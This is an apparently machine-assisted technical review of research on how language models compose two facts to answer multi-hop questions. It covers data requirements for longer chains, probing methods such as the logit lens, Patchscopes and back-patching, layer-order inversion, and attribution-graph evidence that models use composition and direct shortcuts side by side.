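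In Zhang and Chen's experiment, by contrast, an ordinary looped transformer answered almost no questions whose bridge entity was new to two-hop training. The results probably differ because Zhang and Chen held back the bridge entities themselves, whereas the researchers here held back particular facts. Nearly every entity here still appeared as a bridge in many training examples, so the model had plenty of practice at putting it in a reusable form. Looping makes stored facts available again, but a model may still have to learn, for each entity, how to feed its own output back in.

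Writing out the bridge entity solves the same problem without changing the architecture. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* cites an experiment on the same kind of data in which models trained to write the intermediate step scored nearly 100 per cent, even when neither fact had appeared in a two-hop question during training.

It is less clear how far the mismatch affects large pretrained models. In the eight-layer model, the upper layers contribute almost nothing to recalling a single fact. Geva and colleagues found that in GPT-2 and GPT-J, even a one-hop lookup finishes in the upper layers, so training on single facts would give those layers some training in recall. That may be why OLMo, in the experiments by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, could use a newly learned fact about a mayor as the second hop of a question without having been trained to use it in that position. The partial success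 of back-patching also suggests that some large models can already reuse a late hidden state as an input. The mismatch is a well-supported explanation of failure in small models trained on symbols, but a plausible and incomplete one for language models in general.

### More hops need much more practice

Yao and colleagues studied how much more training data models need as reasoning chains get longer. They trained GPT-2-sized models from scratch on facts about invented people, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on questions of two, three or four hops. The people were arranged in five levels. Each relation led from a person to someone one level up, and every question started at the bottom level. The single facts were the same for every number of hops, so only the questions changed.

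The table gives the smallest number of training questions, among those the researchers tried, that produced more than 80 per cent accuracy on new questions. The percentages show what share this was of all possible questions of that length:

| Hops | 250 people, 10 relations | 500 people, 20 relations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 (80%) | 20,000 (50%) |
| 3 | 20,000 (40%) | 200,000 (25%) |
| 4 | 80,000 (16%) | 2,000,000 (12.5%) |

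In the larger world, each extra hop required ten times as many questions. Accuracy also rose abruptly, from 6.3 per cent with a million four-hop questions to 100 per cent with two million. Yao and colleagues describe the growth in the number of questions needed as exponential. The figures support this, but they cover only three chain lengths, and the amounts tested were widely spaced. The two-hop figures are the smallest amounts they tested.

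As chains got longer, a model had to see a smaller share of the possible questions. In the larger world, each extra hop multiplies the number of possible questions by 20, but the number a model had to see grew only by a factor of ten. A model that sees one in eight of the possible four-hop questions and then answers all the others correctly can't be relying on memorised answers alone.

To find out why the models needed so much data, Yao and colleagues limited the first two relations in four-hop questions to a single choice each. The model then learned the task from 20,000 questions, one hundredth of the usual number, although the chains were just as long. The need for data therefore comes mainly from the number of different combinations of relations rather than from having to make four lookups.

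Training in stages also reduced the amount of data needed. When training started with two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop questions, 100,000 four-hop questions were enough for perfect accuracy in the larger world. Including the 132,000 shorter questions, the total was less than an eighth of what a model needed when trained on four-hop questions alone. Mixing the same questions together from the beginning gave only modest gains. A model trained in stages first builds the mechanism for early lookups and then extends it, whereas a model trained only on four-hop questions has to develop all the lookups at the same time.

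These thresholds may depend on how long the models trained. Most runs lasted 20,000 steps, and the hardest lasted 40,000. After that many steps in Wang and colleagues' main experiment, the model still looked as if it had only memorised its training data. Some of the models that scored near chance with too little data might have generalised after hundreds of thousands more steps, so the thresholds are best read as the amount of data a model needs within a fixed amount of training.

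In the 250-person world, GPT-2 models with up to 770 million parameters needed about as many questions as the smallest model. In the larger world, a GPT-2 pretrained on ordinary text still needed 200,000 three-hop and two million four-hop questions.

Depth matters as well as data. In Yao and colleagues' tests of shallow networks, each extra hop seemed to need about one more layer. A successful four-hop model did its lookups in sequence across the layers. Replacing the first bridge entity had the most effect at layer 1, replacing the second at layers 2 and 3, and replacing later ones at higher layers. All the bridge entities appeared at the last token of the question, because the head entity came after all the relations and the model couldn't start any earlier.

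In Yao and colleagues' two-hop tests, each second fact had typically appeared as a second hop in eight or more training questions. The models' perfect scores are therefore comparable only with the top row of the four-way table. They show that a model can learn to recombine facts that were already used in combinations during training, but not how it would handle a fact it had seen only on its own.

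### A trillion tokens of ordinary text

Large language models learn from text that nobody designed to teach composition. The birth-year test in *Physics of Language Models* shows that small models learn little composition from such text, even when the prompt supplies the facts. After at least a trillion tokens of training, the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50 per cent, and all the other models scored within 5 percentage points of the 33.3 per cent guessing rate.

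Transformers of every size recalled a stated birth year at least 99.5 per cent of the time, even with 500 tokens of unrelated text in between, so poor reading of the prompt doesn't explain the failure. The architecture isn't the limit either, because Sanford and colleagues proved that a few layers are enough for two hops over facts in the prompt. The birth years also came before the sentences that linked people, which should make the task easier. When a model reads that Anna was born in the same year as Ben, it could immediately look up Ben's year and store it at that position for later.

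Llama 3 8B Instruct, which is about the same size, did better in Balesni and colleagues' experiment. It answered some two-hop questions directly from facts about eleven couples in the prompt. Several differences could explain the better result.

One difference is the training. Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model Balesni and colleagues used, was trained on about 15 times as many tokens as the 8-billion-parameter models in *Physics of Language Models*. Their model had also been further trained to follow instructions, whereas *Physics of Language Models* tested models straight after pretraining. That later training may have included many questions about a supplied text. *Physics of Language Models* argues that missing skills are hard to add that late, and recommends including examples of reasoning from the beginning. If that is right, the extra pretraining is the more likely cause.

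The prompts differed too. The birth-year test gave no worked examples and ended with an unfinished sentence, "[Name] was born in the year of". The same words appeared three times earlier in the prompt, each time followed by a year. A model trained only to continue text may copy one of those years, which would give a score of about one third. An instruction-tuned model is more likely to treat the sentence as a question. However, *Physics of Language Models* reports that other wordings and answer formats made no difference, which is evidence that the prompt isn't the whole explanation.

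The names may also have mattered. Balesni and colleagues chose names that were single tokens for Llama, while the birth-year test used random full names, which usually take several tokens. Wang and colleagues found that their model took longer to generalise when each entity was represented by two tokens, both of which also appeared in other entities.

Finally, the two results may be closer than they look, because the tests had different numbers of possible answers. Suppose a model follows the link correctly in a fraction q of cases and otherwise guesses among n answers. Its accuracy is then

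q + (1 − q)/n

With three possible years, where guessing scores 33 per cent, an accuracy of 50 per cent means that q is 0.25. The same model would score about 32 per cent with eleven possible cities, where guessing scores only 9 per cent. An experimenter might call the first score barely better than chance and the second a clear success, although the underlying ability is identical. With 1,000 questions at each prompt length, the 50 per cent score is far above what luck would produce.

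Researchers could measure how much the later training contributes by giving the birth-year test to both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama. The trained transformers from *Physics of Language Models* are public, so researchers could also give them the questions about eleven couples, with and without worked examples.

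## Looking for the bridge entity inside the network

In small transformers trained on symbols, researchers could detect the bridge entity in the hidden states and test whether the answer depended on it. They can do the same with large pretrained models, though the results are messier. For example, a researcher gives the model "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", looks for a representation of John Lennon in the hidden states, and tries to find out whether it affects the answer.

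### Two ways to read a hidden state

The logit lens, which Brauer and colleagues used on filler tokens, applies the network's final step to an intermediate hidden state. If h is that state and U is the matrix that normally turns the top hidden state into a score for every token, then

p(token) = softmax(LayerNorm(h) · U)

LayerNorm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In a looped model from *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, the lens shows that at the position of the second relation, the relation's own probability starts to fall at layer 6 and the answer's starts to rise. The second hop therefore seems to begin at that layer.

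In large models, the lens has two drawbacks. It returns single tokens, so a high probability for "John" could mean Lennon or another John. It also relies on early layers representing things the same way as the last layer, which they often don't, so it can miss an entity that is present.

Patchscopes avoids both problems by having the model describe the hidden state in words. The researcher runs the model on the question and copies the hidden state at "Imagine" after, say, layer 8. A second prompt lists a few names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends with the letter x. The researcher replaces the hidden state at x with the copied one and lets the model continue. If it writes "John Lennon: John Lennon was an English singer", the copied state contained enough information to identify him. *Patchscopes* (2024) describes each reading by the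 prompt, position, model and layer of both the copied state and the state it replaces, and treats the logit lens as a special case.

However, the copied state still passes through the remaining layers, which may do more than describe it. A state that combines "performer" with "Imagine" might not represent Lennon until those layers retrieve the association with him. A successful reading therefore shows that the model can get from this state to Lennon, but not that it had already done so when the state was copied. Biran and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer the method, because information the model can extract in one prompt is probably also available when it answers the question.

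### Readable but unused

Early in grokking, the bridge entity could be read from inside Wang and colleagues' model, but the model hardly used it. The same can happen in pretrained models. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The country is the bridge entity, and the model never writes it. From layer 12 onwards, a simple classifier identified the country from the hidden state at the prompt's last token with 92 to 100 per cent accuracy. Merin then replaced that whole hidden state with one from a question about a city in another country, and the answer stayed the same at every layer tested up to layer 20.

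The same replacement at the last token of the city's name, in layers 4 to 12, changed the model's answer to the other country's capital in 82 to 84 per cent of prompts.

Merin also replaced only the part of the hidden state that distinguishes one country from another, after removing what came directly from the letters of the city's name. This changed the answer in 79 per cent of 1,038 pairs of questions. But each country has only one capital, so the part that distinguishes France from Japan also distinguishes Paris from Tokyo. A model with a direct link from Lyon to Paris could give the same result. The experiment shows where the important information is, but not whether it represents the bridge entity or the answer.

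Conversely, a classifier's failure to detect information doesn't show that the information is absent. Merin tested this with a digit copied from the question. Comparing prompts that differed only in that digit showed that it was present at the last token in all four models. A classifier given one prompt at a time identified the digit at most 52 per cent of the time, even after training on about 45,000 questions.

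An entity can also be present in a form that later layers can't use, as seen in the small models trained on symbols. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) tested this in trained transformers. In the running example, this would mean replacing the hidden state for "Lennon" in "Lennon, spouse" with the one that follows "Imagine, performer". The model should still produce "Yoko Ono", but the replacement failed completely for the kinds of two-hop question that the model had not learned to answer. To fix this, the paper adds training examples in which the model reads an entity's name and returns the same name, so that it learns to treat the two forms as one.

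### Scoring each hop

In February 2024, before they built SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues looked for each hop separately in LLaMA-2. They used 45,595 questions of 52 types. In one question, "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula.

For the first hop they defined a recall score, which is the logarithm of the logit-lens probability of the first token of the bridge entity's name. They measured it at the end of the phrase that describes him:

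recall = log p("Stevie"), read from the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'"

They then changed the question so that it no longer described Wonder, and checked whether his score was higher for the original. One change replaced the song, giving "the singer of 'Thriller'", and the other replaced the relation, giving "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". Changing the relation is the better test of a lookup, because when only the song changes, a mere association between "Superstition" and Wonder would be enough to make his score higher for the original question.

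To study the second hop, they compared the model's predictions for the two-hop question with its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If p₂ and p₁ are the two probability distributions over the next token, the consistency score is

consistency = −½ · [H(p₁, p₂) + H(p₂, p₁)]

where H is the cross-entropy, which is large when one distribution gives little probability to tokens that the other considers likely. A higher consistency score therefore means more similar predictions. The researchers preferred this to accuracy because a model could be wrong about Wonder's mother and still use its mistaken belief in both questions.

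They then moved the hidden state x slightly in the direction that raises recall fastest:

x(α) = x + α · ∇recall(x)

If consistency also rises as α increases from zero, a stronger representation of Wonder makes the model answer more as it would if the question had named him. They counted this as evidence of the second hop. The table gives the percentage of questions with the expected result at the best layer:

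| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song replaced | 71 | 72 | 78 | 50 |
| First hop, relation replaced | 63 | 64 | 76 | 50 |
| Second hop | 64 | 65 | 61 | 50 |

Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. In the 7B model, both tests succeeded for at most 46 per cent of questions when the song was different and 38 per cent when the relation was different. The rate expected by chance was 25 per cent.

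The share of questions for which the model makes each hop may be much lower than these percentages, because the score can also move in the expected direction when the model doesn't make the hop. If the score always moves that way when the model makes the hop, and does so half the time when it doesn't, a result of 71 per cent means the model makes the first hop in 42 per cent of questions. On the same assumption, 64 per cent means it makes the second hop in 28 per cent.

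The combined result is also close to the 0.45 (0.71 × 0.64) expected if the two tests were unrelated. If the model used a complete two-hop pathway for some questions and nothing like it for others, the two tests should succeed together more often. This comparison is rough because the best results for the two hops come from different layers. In the 7B model, the first-hop result with the song replaced peaks in the last layer, too late for the information to reach the end of the question in the same forward pass.

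Some types of question did much better than average. Up to 12 of the 52 types passed Yang and colleagues' threshold for strong evidence of both hops together, which was 64 per cent (80 per cent of 80 per cent). They write that the pathway appears in more than 80 per cent of prompts for certain types, but a type could pass the threshold with less than that. One type, about national anthems, did reach 82 per cent in the 13B model. Several types contain only a few dozen questions, and choosing the best layer for each type will have made some look better than they are.

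The recall score also depends on a single token of a name, and raising the probability of "Stevie" may not be the same as strengthening the information the model stores about Wonder. The researchers found that raising the score in the middle and late layers usually makes the model more likely to write Wonder's name if a comma follows the description. They also warn that the pathway they measured may not be the one that determines the answer.

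### The bridge entity early, the answer late

Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to follow the two hops through the network. They wrote 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata. For each of six models, they filtered out questions the model could answer by guessing or through a direct link, which left between 70,000 and 74,000. From these they drew a few hundred questions that the model answered correctly and a few hundred that it got wrong even though it answered a separate question about each fact correctly. Some of the correct answers may still have come from memorised compositions, which the filter does not remove.

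The researchers looked for the bridge entity at the last token of the head entity's name ("Imagine") and for the answer at the last token of the question ("is"). Each table cell gives the percentage of questions for which they could decode the entity, followed by the average layer where it first appeared.

| Model (layers) | Bridge, right answers | Bridge, wrong answers | Answer, right answers | Answer, wrong answers |
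|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56%, 8.9 | 41%, 9.1 | 73%, 16.2 | 47%, 17.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49%, 7.7 | 48%, 7.4 | 71%, 16.9 | 33%, 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46%, 8.9 | 46%, 11.9 | 74%, 13.5 | 40%, 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63%, 27.1 | 57%, 29.2 | 86%, 30.7 | 50%, 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, 5.4 | 78%, 4.9 | 80%, 14.1 | 65%, 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, 5.0 | 61%, 6.3 | 77%, 13.5 | 52%, 17.2 |

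In every model, the bridge entity appeared earlier on average than the answer, as it would if the model did two lookups in sequence. The researchers could decode the bridge entity in 41 to 78 per cent of cases, including many in which the model then answered wrongly. Merin's replacements in Qwen took effect at the city's name from layer 4, which also suggests that the important information forms early at the name in the question.

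Between these two stages, information has to travel from "Imagine" to "is". Biran and colleagues tested for this by blocking attention between the two positions in seven layers at a time and looking for Lennon at the last token. At least one method detected the transfer in 78 to 97 per cent of the questions that the models answered correctly, mostly in the middle layers. The test can't show what information travels, because a model with a direct link between "Imagine" and Yoko Ono would also fail if information from the song's title couldn't reach its last token.

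The bridge entity tended to appear later when the models answered wrongly. In LLaMA 3 8B, for example, it first appeared at layer 8.9 on average for right answers and 11.9 for wrong ones. The transfer came later for right answers, at layer 10.2 on average, than for wrong ones, at 7.5. So the bridge entity usually appeared before the transfer when the model was right, and after the transfer had begun when it was wrong. This would explain how a model could store both facts and still fail to combine them.

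The bridge entity appeared later for wrong answers in only four of the six models, by just 0.2 layers in one of them, and slightly earlier in the other two. The researchers also used different criteria for the transfer, since blocking attention had to make a right answer wrong, while any change in the text was enough for a wrong answer. If the model is less certain of its wrong answers, they may change more easily, which would make the transfer seem to begin earlier.

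Surprisingly, Patchscopes decoded the correct answer from the last token in 33 to 65 per cent of the questions that the models got wrong (last column of the table). The model may have computed the correct answer but output a different one, or the extra layers in the second prompt may have completed a lookup that the model hadn't finished. The result could also be luck, because the procedure allows many attempts. For each layer they read from, Biran and colleagues put the hidden state into every layer of the second prompt, generated three continuations each time, and counted a success if any of them named the right entity. For a 32-layer model, that makes 96 attempts per layer read.

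### Back-patching

Back-patching lets a model that identifies Lennon too late use its earlier layers again. For example, the hidden state at "Imagine" might first represent Lennon after layer 12, while the fact about his marriage is in layer 10. The researcher copies that hidden state, runs the same question again, and inserts the copy at layer 5. Layer 10 then receives a state that already represents Lennon and can add information about Ono, which later layers can pass to the end of the question. Back-patching doesn't change the model's weights or require the researcher to know the bridge entity.

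Biran and colleagues tried back-patching at "Imagine" and, separately, at the last token. It corrected 32 to 66 per cent of the models' wrong answers, depending on the model and position. In the LLaMA models it worked slightly better at the last token, usually with a state from an upper layer inserted into a lower one, which fits the idea that too few suitable layers remain for the second hop. At "Imagine" it worked best with states from fairly low layers, which suggests that some failures came from an unfinished first hop.

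The repair rate is easy to overestimate because it uses the best pair of layers for each question, chosen after seeing which pairs worked. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs in which the first layer is later than the second. If each pair had a one in a thousand chance of producing the right answer by accident, and the attempts were independent, trying all 496 would repair 39 per cent of the failures by chance. The attempts aren't independent, so this figure only illustrates the effect of searching many pairs. Back-patching left 100 per cent of the correct answers intact under the same selection rule, which required only one harmless pair for each question.

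Luck probably doesn't fully explain the successful repairs. The successful pairs fall in particular regions of the network, and LLaMA 3 70B had a lower repair rate at both positions than Pythia 12B, even though it has 3,160 possible pairs and Pythia 12B has 630. But some regions may be more sensitive to any disturbance.

A stronger test would be to choose one pair of layers using half of the questions, apply it to the other half, and count both the answers it corrected and those it made wrong. Repeating the full search with hidden states from unrelated questions would show how many right answers appear by chance. If the real states corrected far more answers than the unrelated ones, the evidence for a late second hop would be much stronger. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching isn't yet a practical way to answer questions, because only some pairs of layers work and nobody knows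 in advance which ones.

Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025) come closer to the first of these tests in *Auto-Patching*. They always copied from layer 15 to layer 8 of LLaMA 2 7B and trained a classifier to choose the positions. Accuracy on 1,024 two-hop questions rose from 18.5 to 23.6 per cent, compared with 27.4 per cent when the model could write out its reasoning. The net gain equals about 6 per cent of the original failures, whereas Biran and colleagues repaired about 42 per cent with the same model.

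The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Jan and colleagues didn't restrict their questions to facts the model had learned, and back-patching can't supply a missing fact. Their gain was more than half of what written reasoning achieved, which is respectable for a fixed pair of layers. However, the classifier's training examples appear to come from the same 1,024 questions. It selected almost every position for patching, so it had probably learned little about individual questions.

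### Answers that appear before the first bridge entity

Biran and colleagues also looked for the bridge entity at the last token. In three of the six models, it first appeared there later, on average, than the answer did. In LLaMA 3 70B, the average layers were 35.2 for the bridge entity and 30.7 for the answer. This suggests that the two lookups may not always happen in order. However, the model could still have used Lennon at "Imagine", where he appeared earlier, so the result doesn't rule out a sequence of lookups.

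Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found a clearer exception in longer chains. They applied the same Patchscopes procedure to MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops, and kept those for which the model correctly answered both the full question and every single-fact question. The table shows the average layer at which they could first decode the first bridge entity, at the end of the head entity's name, and the answer, at the last token:

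| Model | Hops | First bridge entity | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

In two-hop questions, the bridge entity appears in a much earlier layer than the answer, as Biran and colleagues found. In Llama's four-hop questions, the answer appears before even the first of the three bridge entities, which Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. This is hard to reconcile with the model making four lookups in order, because the answer should then appear last. GPT-J's averages don't show the inversion for any number of hops.

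For Llama, Liu and colleagues also counted individual questions in which both entities were decodable. Of these, the answer appeared strictly earlier in 37 per cent of two-hop questions, 46 per cent of three-hop questions and 70 per cent of four-hop questions. A random order would give about 47, 44 and 45 per cent, allowing for ties. The two-hop results therefore favour the expected order only modestly, and the three-hop results show no clear order. The reversal in four-hop questions is too large to be chance variation between questions, although it comes from only 116 of them.

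### Recall, shortcut or noise

Liu and colleagues explain the inversion by arguing that a model can begin to recall the result of one lookup before it finishes the previous one. In Geva and colleagues' description of how models retrieve single facts, early MLPs recall associations and later attention selects among them. Liu and colleagues' recall-and-extract account extends the recall to every token of the question. The words of the question together may be enough for the hidden state at the last token to indicate an answer before the hidden state at the head entity's name represents the first bridge entity.

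They write the probability of an answer as a sum over possible routes. For the question about "Imagine", this is approximately:

P(Ono) ≈ P(step by step) · P(Lennon | Imagine, performer) · P(Ono | Lennon, spouse) + P(direct) · P(Ono | the whole question) + other routes

The first term represents two successive lookups, and the second represents direct recall, which the researchers compare to intuition. On this account, the sequence that Biran and colleagues saw is the most likely route in two-hop questions rather than a fixed procedure. Back-patching would work because it strengthens early recall of the answer, and a model would fail when it recalls too little or selects the wrong thing. The account fits these observations, but a mixture of routes could fit almost any order of appearance. Its value therefore depends on whether the early signal is real and affects the answer.

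If the model guesses the answer directly from the question's wording, it is taking a shortcut, since it skips the bridge entities. Liu and colleagues accept this for some cases, describing shortcuts as direct use of the intuition-like signal. In Llama, the answer to a four-hop question appears at layer 4.2, while the answer to a two-hop question appears at layer 10.1. It would be odd for four lookups to finish in fewer layers than two. A guess could easily appear earlier for a longer question, because the wording contains more clues about the kind of answer needed. The researchers checked that the model knew each individual fact, but that doesn't exclude questions it could also answer by guessing.

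The early signal may also be partly an artefact. When Patchscopes reads a very early layer, the state may contain so little information that the model writes something almost at random. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this text can mention common entities, such as countries and cities, that happen to match the one they are looking for. Recording the first layer at which an entity appears makes this worse, because a single chance match in an early layer determines the result, whatever the later layers show. With 96 attempts per layer, the first five layers give 480 chances for such a match, about as many as the search over pairs in back-patching. If answers to longer chains are more often common names, chance matches would make those answers seem to appear earlier.

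The researchers tried to reduce this noise by keeping only the 10% of generated texts most similar to the question. The inversion in Llama's four-hop questions became smaller but did not disappear. The gap between the first bridge entity and the answer fell from 1.4 layers to 0.2 when they applied the filter across the whole set of questions, and to 0.8 when they applied it to each question separately. Noise could therefore explain much of the gap. The answer was also easier to find than expected if it came only from the final lookup, but the first bridge entity could be present even if it is hard to decode, as Merin's copied digit shows.

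To test whether the early signal mattered, Liu and colleagues ran each question with and without noise added to the head entity's name. They copied individual activations from the noisy run into the normal one and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer activations at the last few tokens lowered this probability more than replacing them at the head entity's name, especially in longer questions, but in Llama 3 8B it lowered the probability much less.

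The two kinds of evidence therefore come from different models. Llama shows the inversion, but its early activations at the end of the question have little effect on the answer. In GPT-J, those activations have a large effect, but on average the answer doesn't appear before the first bridge entity. Llama's early answer may be another case of information that can be read from the activations but that the model hardly uses. GPT-J's effect can't come from a guess based only on the relations, because the noise altered only the head entity, which would leave such a guess unchanged. The effect could still come from a direct link between the head entity and the answer.

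To help separate these explanations in Llama, researchers could remove the head entity from each four-hop question and apply Patchscopes to the last token again. If the answer still appeared around layer 4, it would be a guess from the wording or a product of noisy decoding. To help distinguish these two, researchers could check how often a wrong answer of the same type appeared, such as another country, because random text should mention equally common countries about equally often. If the early answer disappeared without the head entity, the model would have to be using information about that entity, but this would not show whether it had also used the bridge entities.

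## Tracing composition and shortcut side by side in one model

Liu and colleagues treat the probability of an answer as a sum over several routes, but their measurements don't show two routes at work on the same question. To see that, a researcher has to trace every path from the input to the answer for one prompt. Attribution graphs, a method developed at Anthropic, come close to doing this.

### How an attribution graph works

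A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a map of how neurons affect each other would be hard to read. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) instead builds a replacement model, which swaps the MLPs for a more readable component called a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder learns to imitate the MLPs using features, artificial neurons that are mostly inactive and often respond to one recognisable concept. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features and labelled features by looking at the passages that activated them.

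The imitation is never exact, so for each prompt the researchers add the discrepancies back in as "error nodes", which have no readable meaning. They also copy Haiku's attention patterns (how much each position draws information from each earlier one) and hold them fixed. They can then calculate how strongly each active feature influences later features and the final answer. The attribution graph is a diagram of these influences, with the weak ones removed and features with related meanings grouped by hand.

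Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. The researchers test it by strengthening or suppressing groups of features in Haiku itself and checking whether the other features and the answer change as the graph predicts. They choose the labels and groups before testing, so they can't adjust them to fit the results.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

The prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In its graph, features for Dallas drive features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" drive a group labelled "say a capital", which makes the names of capital cities more likely. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both drive "say Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that doesn't go through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that real two-step reasoning "coexists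 alongside" shortcut reasoning on this prompt.

Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals instead of Austin. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected the Texas features. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

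These results confirm much of the graph, but the Dallas test can't distinguish the two routes because both start at Dallas. Swapping Texas for California, which made Haiku answer "Sacramento", is more informative because it changes only the bridge entity. The researchers found the California features by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. They also tried places that aren't US states, and for some of these they had to add the new features more strongly to change the answer. They suggest that such places fit less naturally into the mechanisms this prompt activates.

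The "capital" test suggests that the Texas features are not simply Austin features under another name, a possibility that Merin's experiment on Qwen did not rule out. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say Austin" while Texas stayed active, so producing the answer at full strength requires the relation as well as Texas.

The swap doesn't show how much the Texas route contributes under normal conditions. To suppress features, the researchers set them to a negative multiple of their usual values, which is a stronger change than switching them off. A route can determine the answer under a change this strong and still have only a modest effect when left alone.

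Gemma 2 2B, an open model much smaller than Haiku, also has both routes, according to *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (August 2025), by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the model activated Texas features and then "say Austin" features, and it also had paths straight from Dallas to Austin.

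### What the graphs miss

Any influence that passes through an error node is invisible in the graph. If the shortcut or the link through Texas looks weak in a graph, it might therefore be strong in the model but missed by the transcoder. According to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, many graphs have too many error nodes for the important paths to be traced at all.

Because attention patterns are held fixed, the graph also can't explain why attention reads from particular positions, though it includes what attention carries between them. If a model fails on a two-hop question because attention reads from "Dallas" too early, as Biran and colleagues suspect happens in some models, the graph won't show the cause. Newer tools address this, and Neuronpedia, a public site for making such graphs, now offers one that also traces attention.

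The main limitation is the choice of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present successful cases, which they call existence proofs. The Dallas prompt therefore shows that a commercial model can use both routes at once, but not how often models do so. The prompts that produce clear graphs may well be the ones where the model's reasoning is tidiest.

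Researchers can avoid the transcoder's errors by tracing the model's own neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, score each neuron by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the answer's score changes with it:

contribution of a neuron ≈ activation × ∂(answer score)/∂(activation)

To calculate that rate, they treated the attention patterns and other nonlinear parts of the network as fixed, but tested the results on the unmodified model. They measured neurons inside the MLP, before its second matrix mixes them. On a grammar task, this gave circuits about 100 times smaller than those found in the MLP's output, and about as small as circuits made from learned features. They also repeated the study of cities, states and capitals in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting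 from a city to its state. Changing the activity of these neurons changed the model's answer. The Texas step is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the transcoder.

### When the intermediate result appears

Surveying many questions requires a less laborious method than making a graph by hand. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, studied 18 tasks that combine two functions. Some are factual, such as finding a film's director and then the director's year of birth. Others involve finding a word's opposite and translating it into Spanish, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

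Their prompts contained ten worked examples and never named the relations. For example, a model would see pairs of song titles and years, then "Heartbreak Hotel", and would have to answer 1935, the year Elvis Presley was born. The researchers left the relations out to avoid pushing the model towards composing, whereas a prompt like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" names both relations.

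On four representative tasks, the compositionality gap fell from 72 per cent in the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39 per cent in the largest (405 billion). Some of these failures may have occurred because the models failed to identify the task. When the prompt also included an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as model size increased, and the 70-billion-parameter model came much closer to closing it.

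To find out how the models reached their correct answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens at every layer and every token of the final question. They recorded the best rank that the intermediate result achieved among all the tokens in the vocabulary, and took its reciprocal:

strength of the intermediate result = 1 ÷ (best rank at any layer)

A value of 1 means the intermediate result was the top token somewhere in the network, and 0.1 means it never rose above tenth place. The analysis included only questions for which the model knew both steps, and only tasks with at least ten correct answers, which left 12 tasks for Llama 3 3B.

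In that model, 82 per cent of the questions had a value either below 0.1 or of at least 0.5. In four other models, the share was between 77 and 85 per cent. The intermediate result was therefore usually either prominent or almost invisible. In the Spanish task, the opposite of the word appeared clearly before its translation in nearly every question. In the film task, the director almost never appeared before the year of birth. The questions about adding 100 and doubling were spread more evenly over the range.

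Accuracy only weakly predicted which pattern a task would show. Across tasks, accuracy explained 22 per cent of the variation in the strength of the intermediate result (r² = 0.22), so models can apparently answer correctly with either pattern.

A much better predictor was how closely a single fixed shift could take the model from the question to the answer. The researchers looked for one vector v that satisfied

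input vector of x + v ≈ output vector of the answer

for as many examples in a task as possible. The better this worked on new examples, the less often the intermediate result appeared (r² = 0.65). Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model computes an answer directly when its training has already arranged inputs and answers in this convenient way, and otherwise goes through the intermediate step.

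The evidence for this idea is still thin. The correlation is based on a dozen tasks, and it fell to 0.30 when the researchers read the hidden states with a form of Patchscopes instead of the logit lens. The measure of fit may also partly reflect how similar a task's answers are. Twentieth-century birth years probably have similar output vectors, so a shift that always pointed to a typical year would fit quite well even if it carried no information about the film. That shift couldn't distinguish 1935 from 1942, so the model must do something more to get the right year.

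Failing to detect a director is also weaker evidence than detecting an opposite, because a lens that reads single tokens can easily miss a person's name. Merin also found that a classifier can fail to detect information that is definitely present. The film results are therefore consistent with a direct route but don't establish one.

Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether the intermediate results visible in the hidden states affected the model's answer. They took a hidden state from a question that asked for the German translation of one word's opposite and put it into a question that asked for the Spanish translation of another word's opposite. If the state represented the first word's opposite itself, the model should translate that opposite into Spanish, which neither question had asked for. On their scale, this answer rose by 0.20, while the second question's original answer fell by 0.95.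 The German translation of the first word's opposite also rose, by 0.24, so the state also contained some information about the task it came from.

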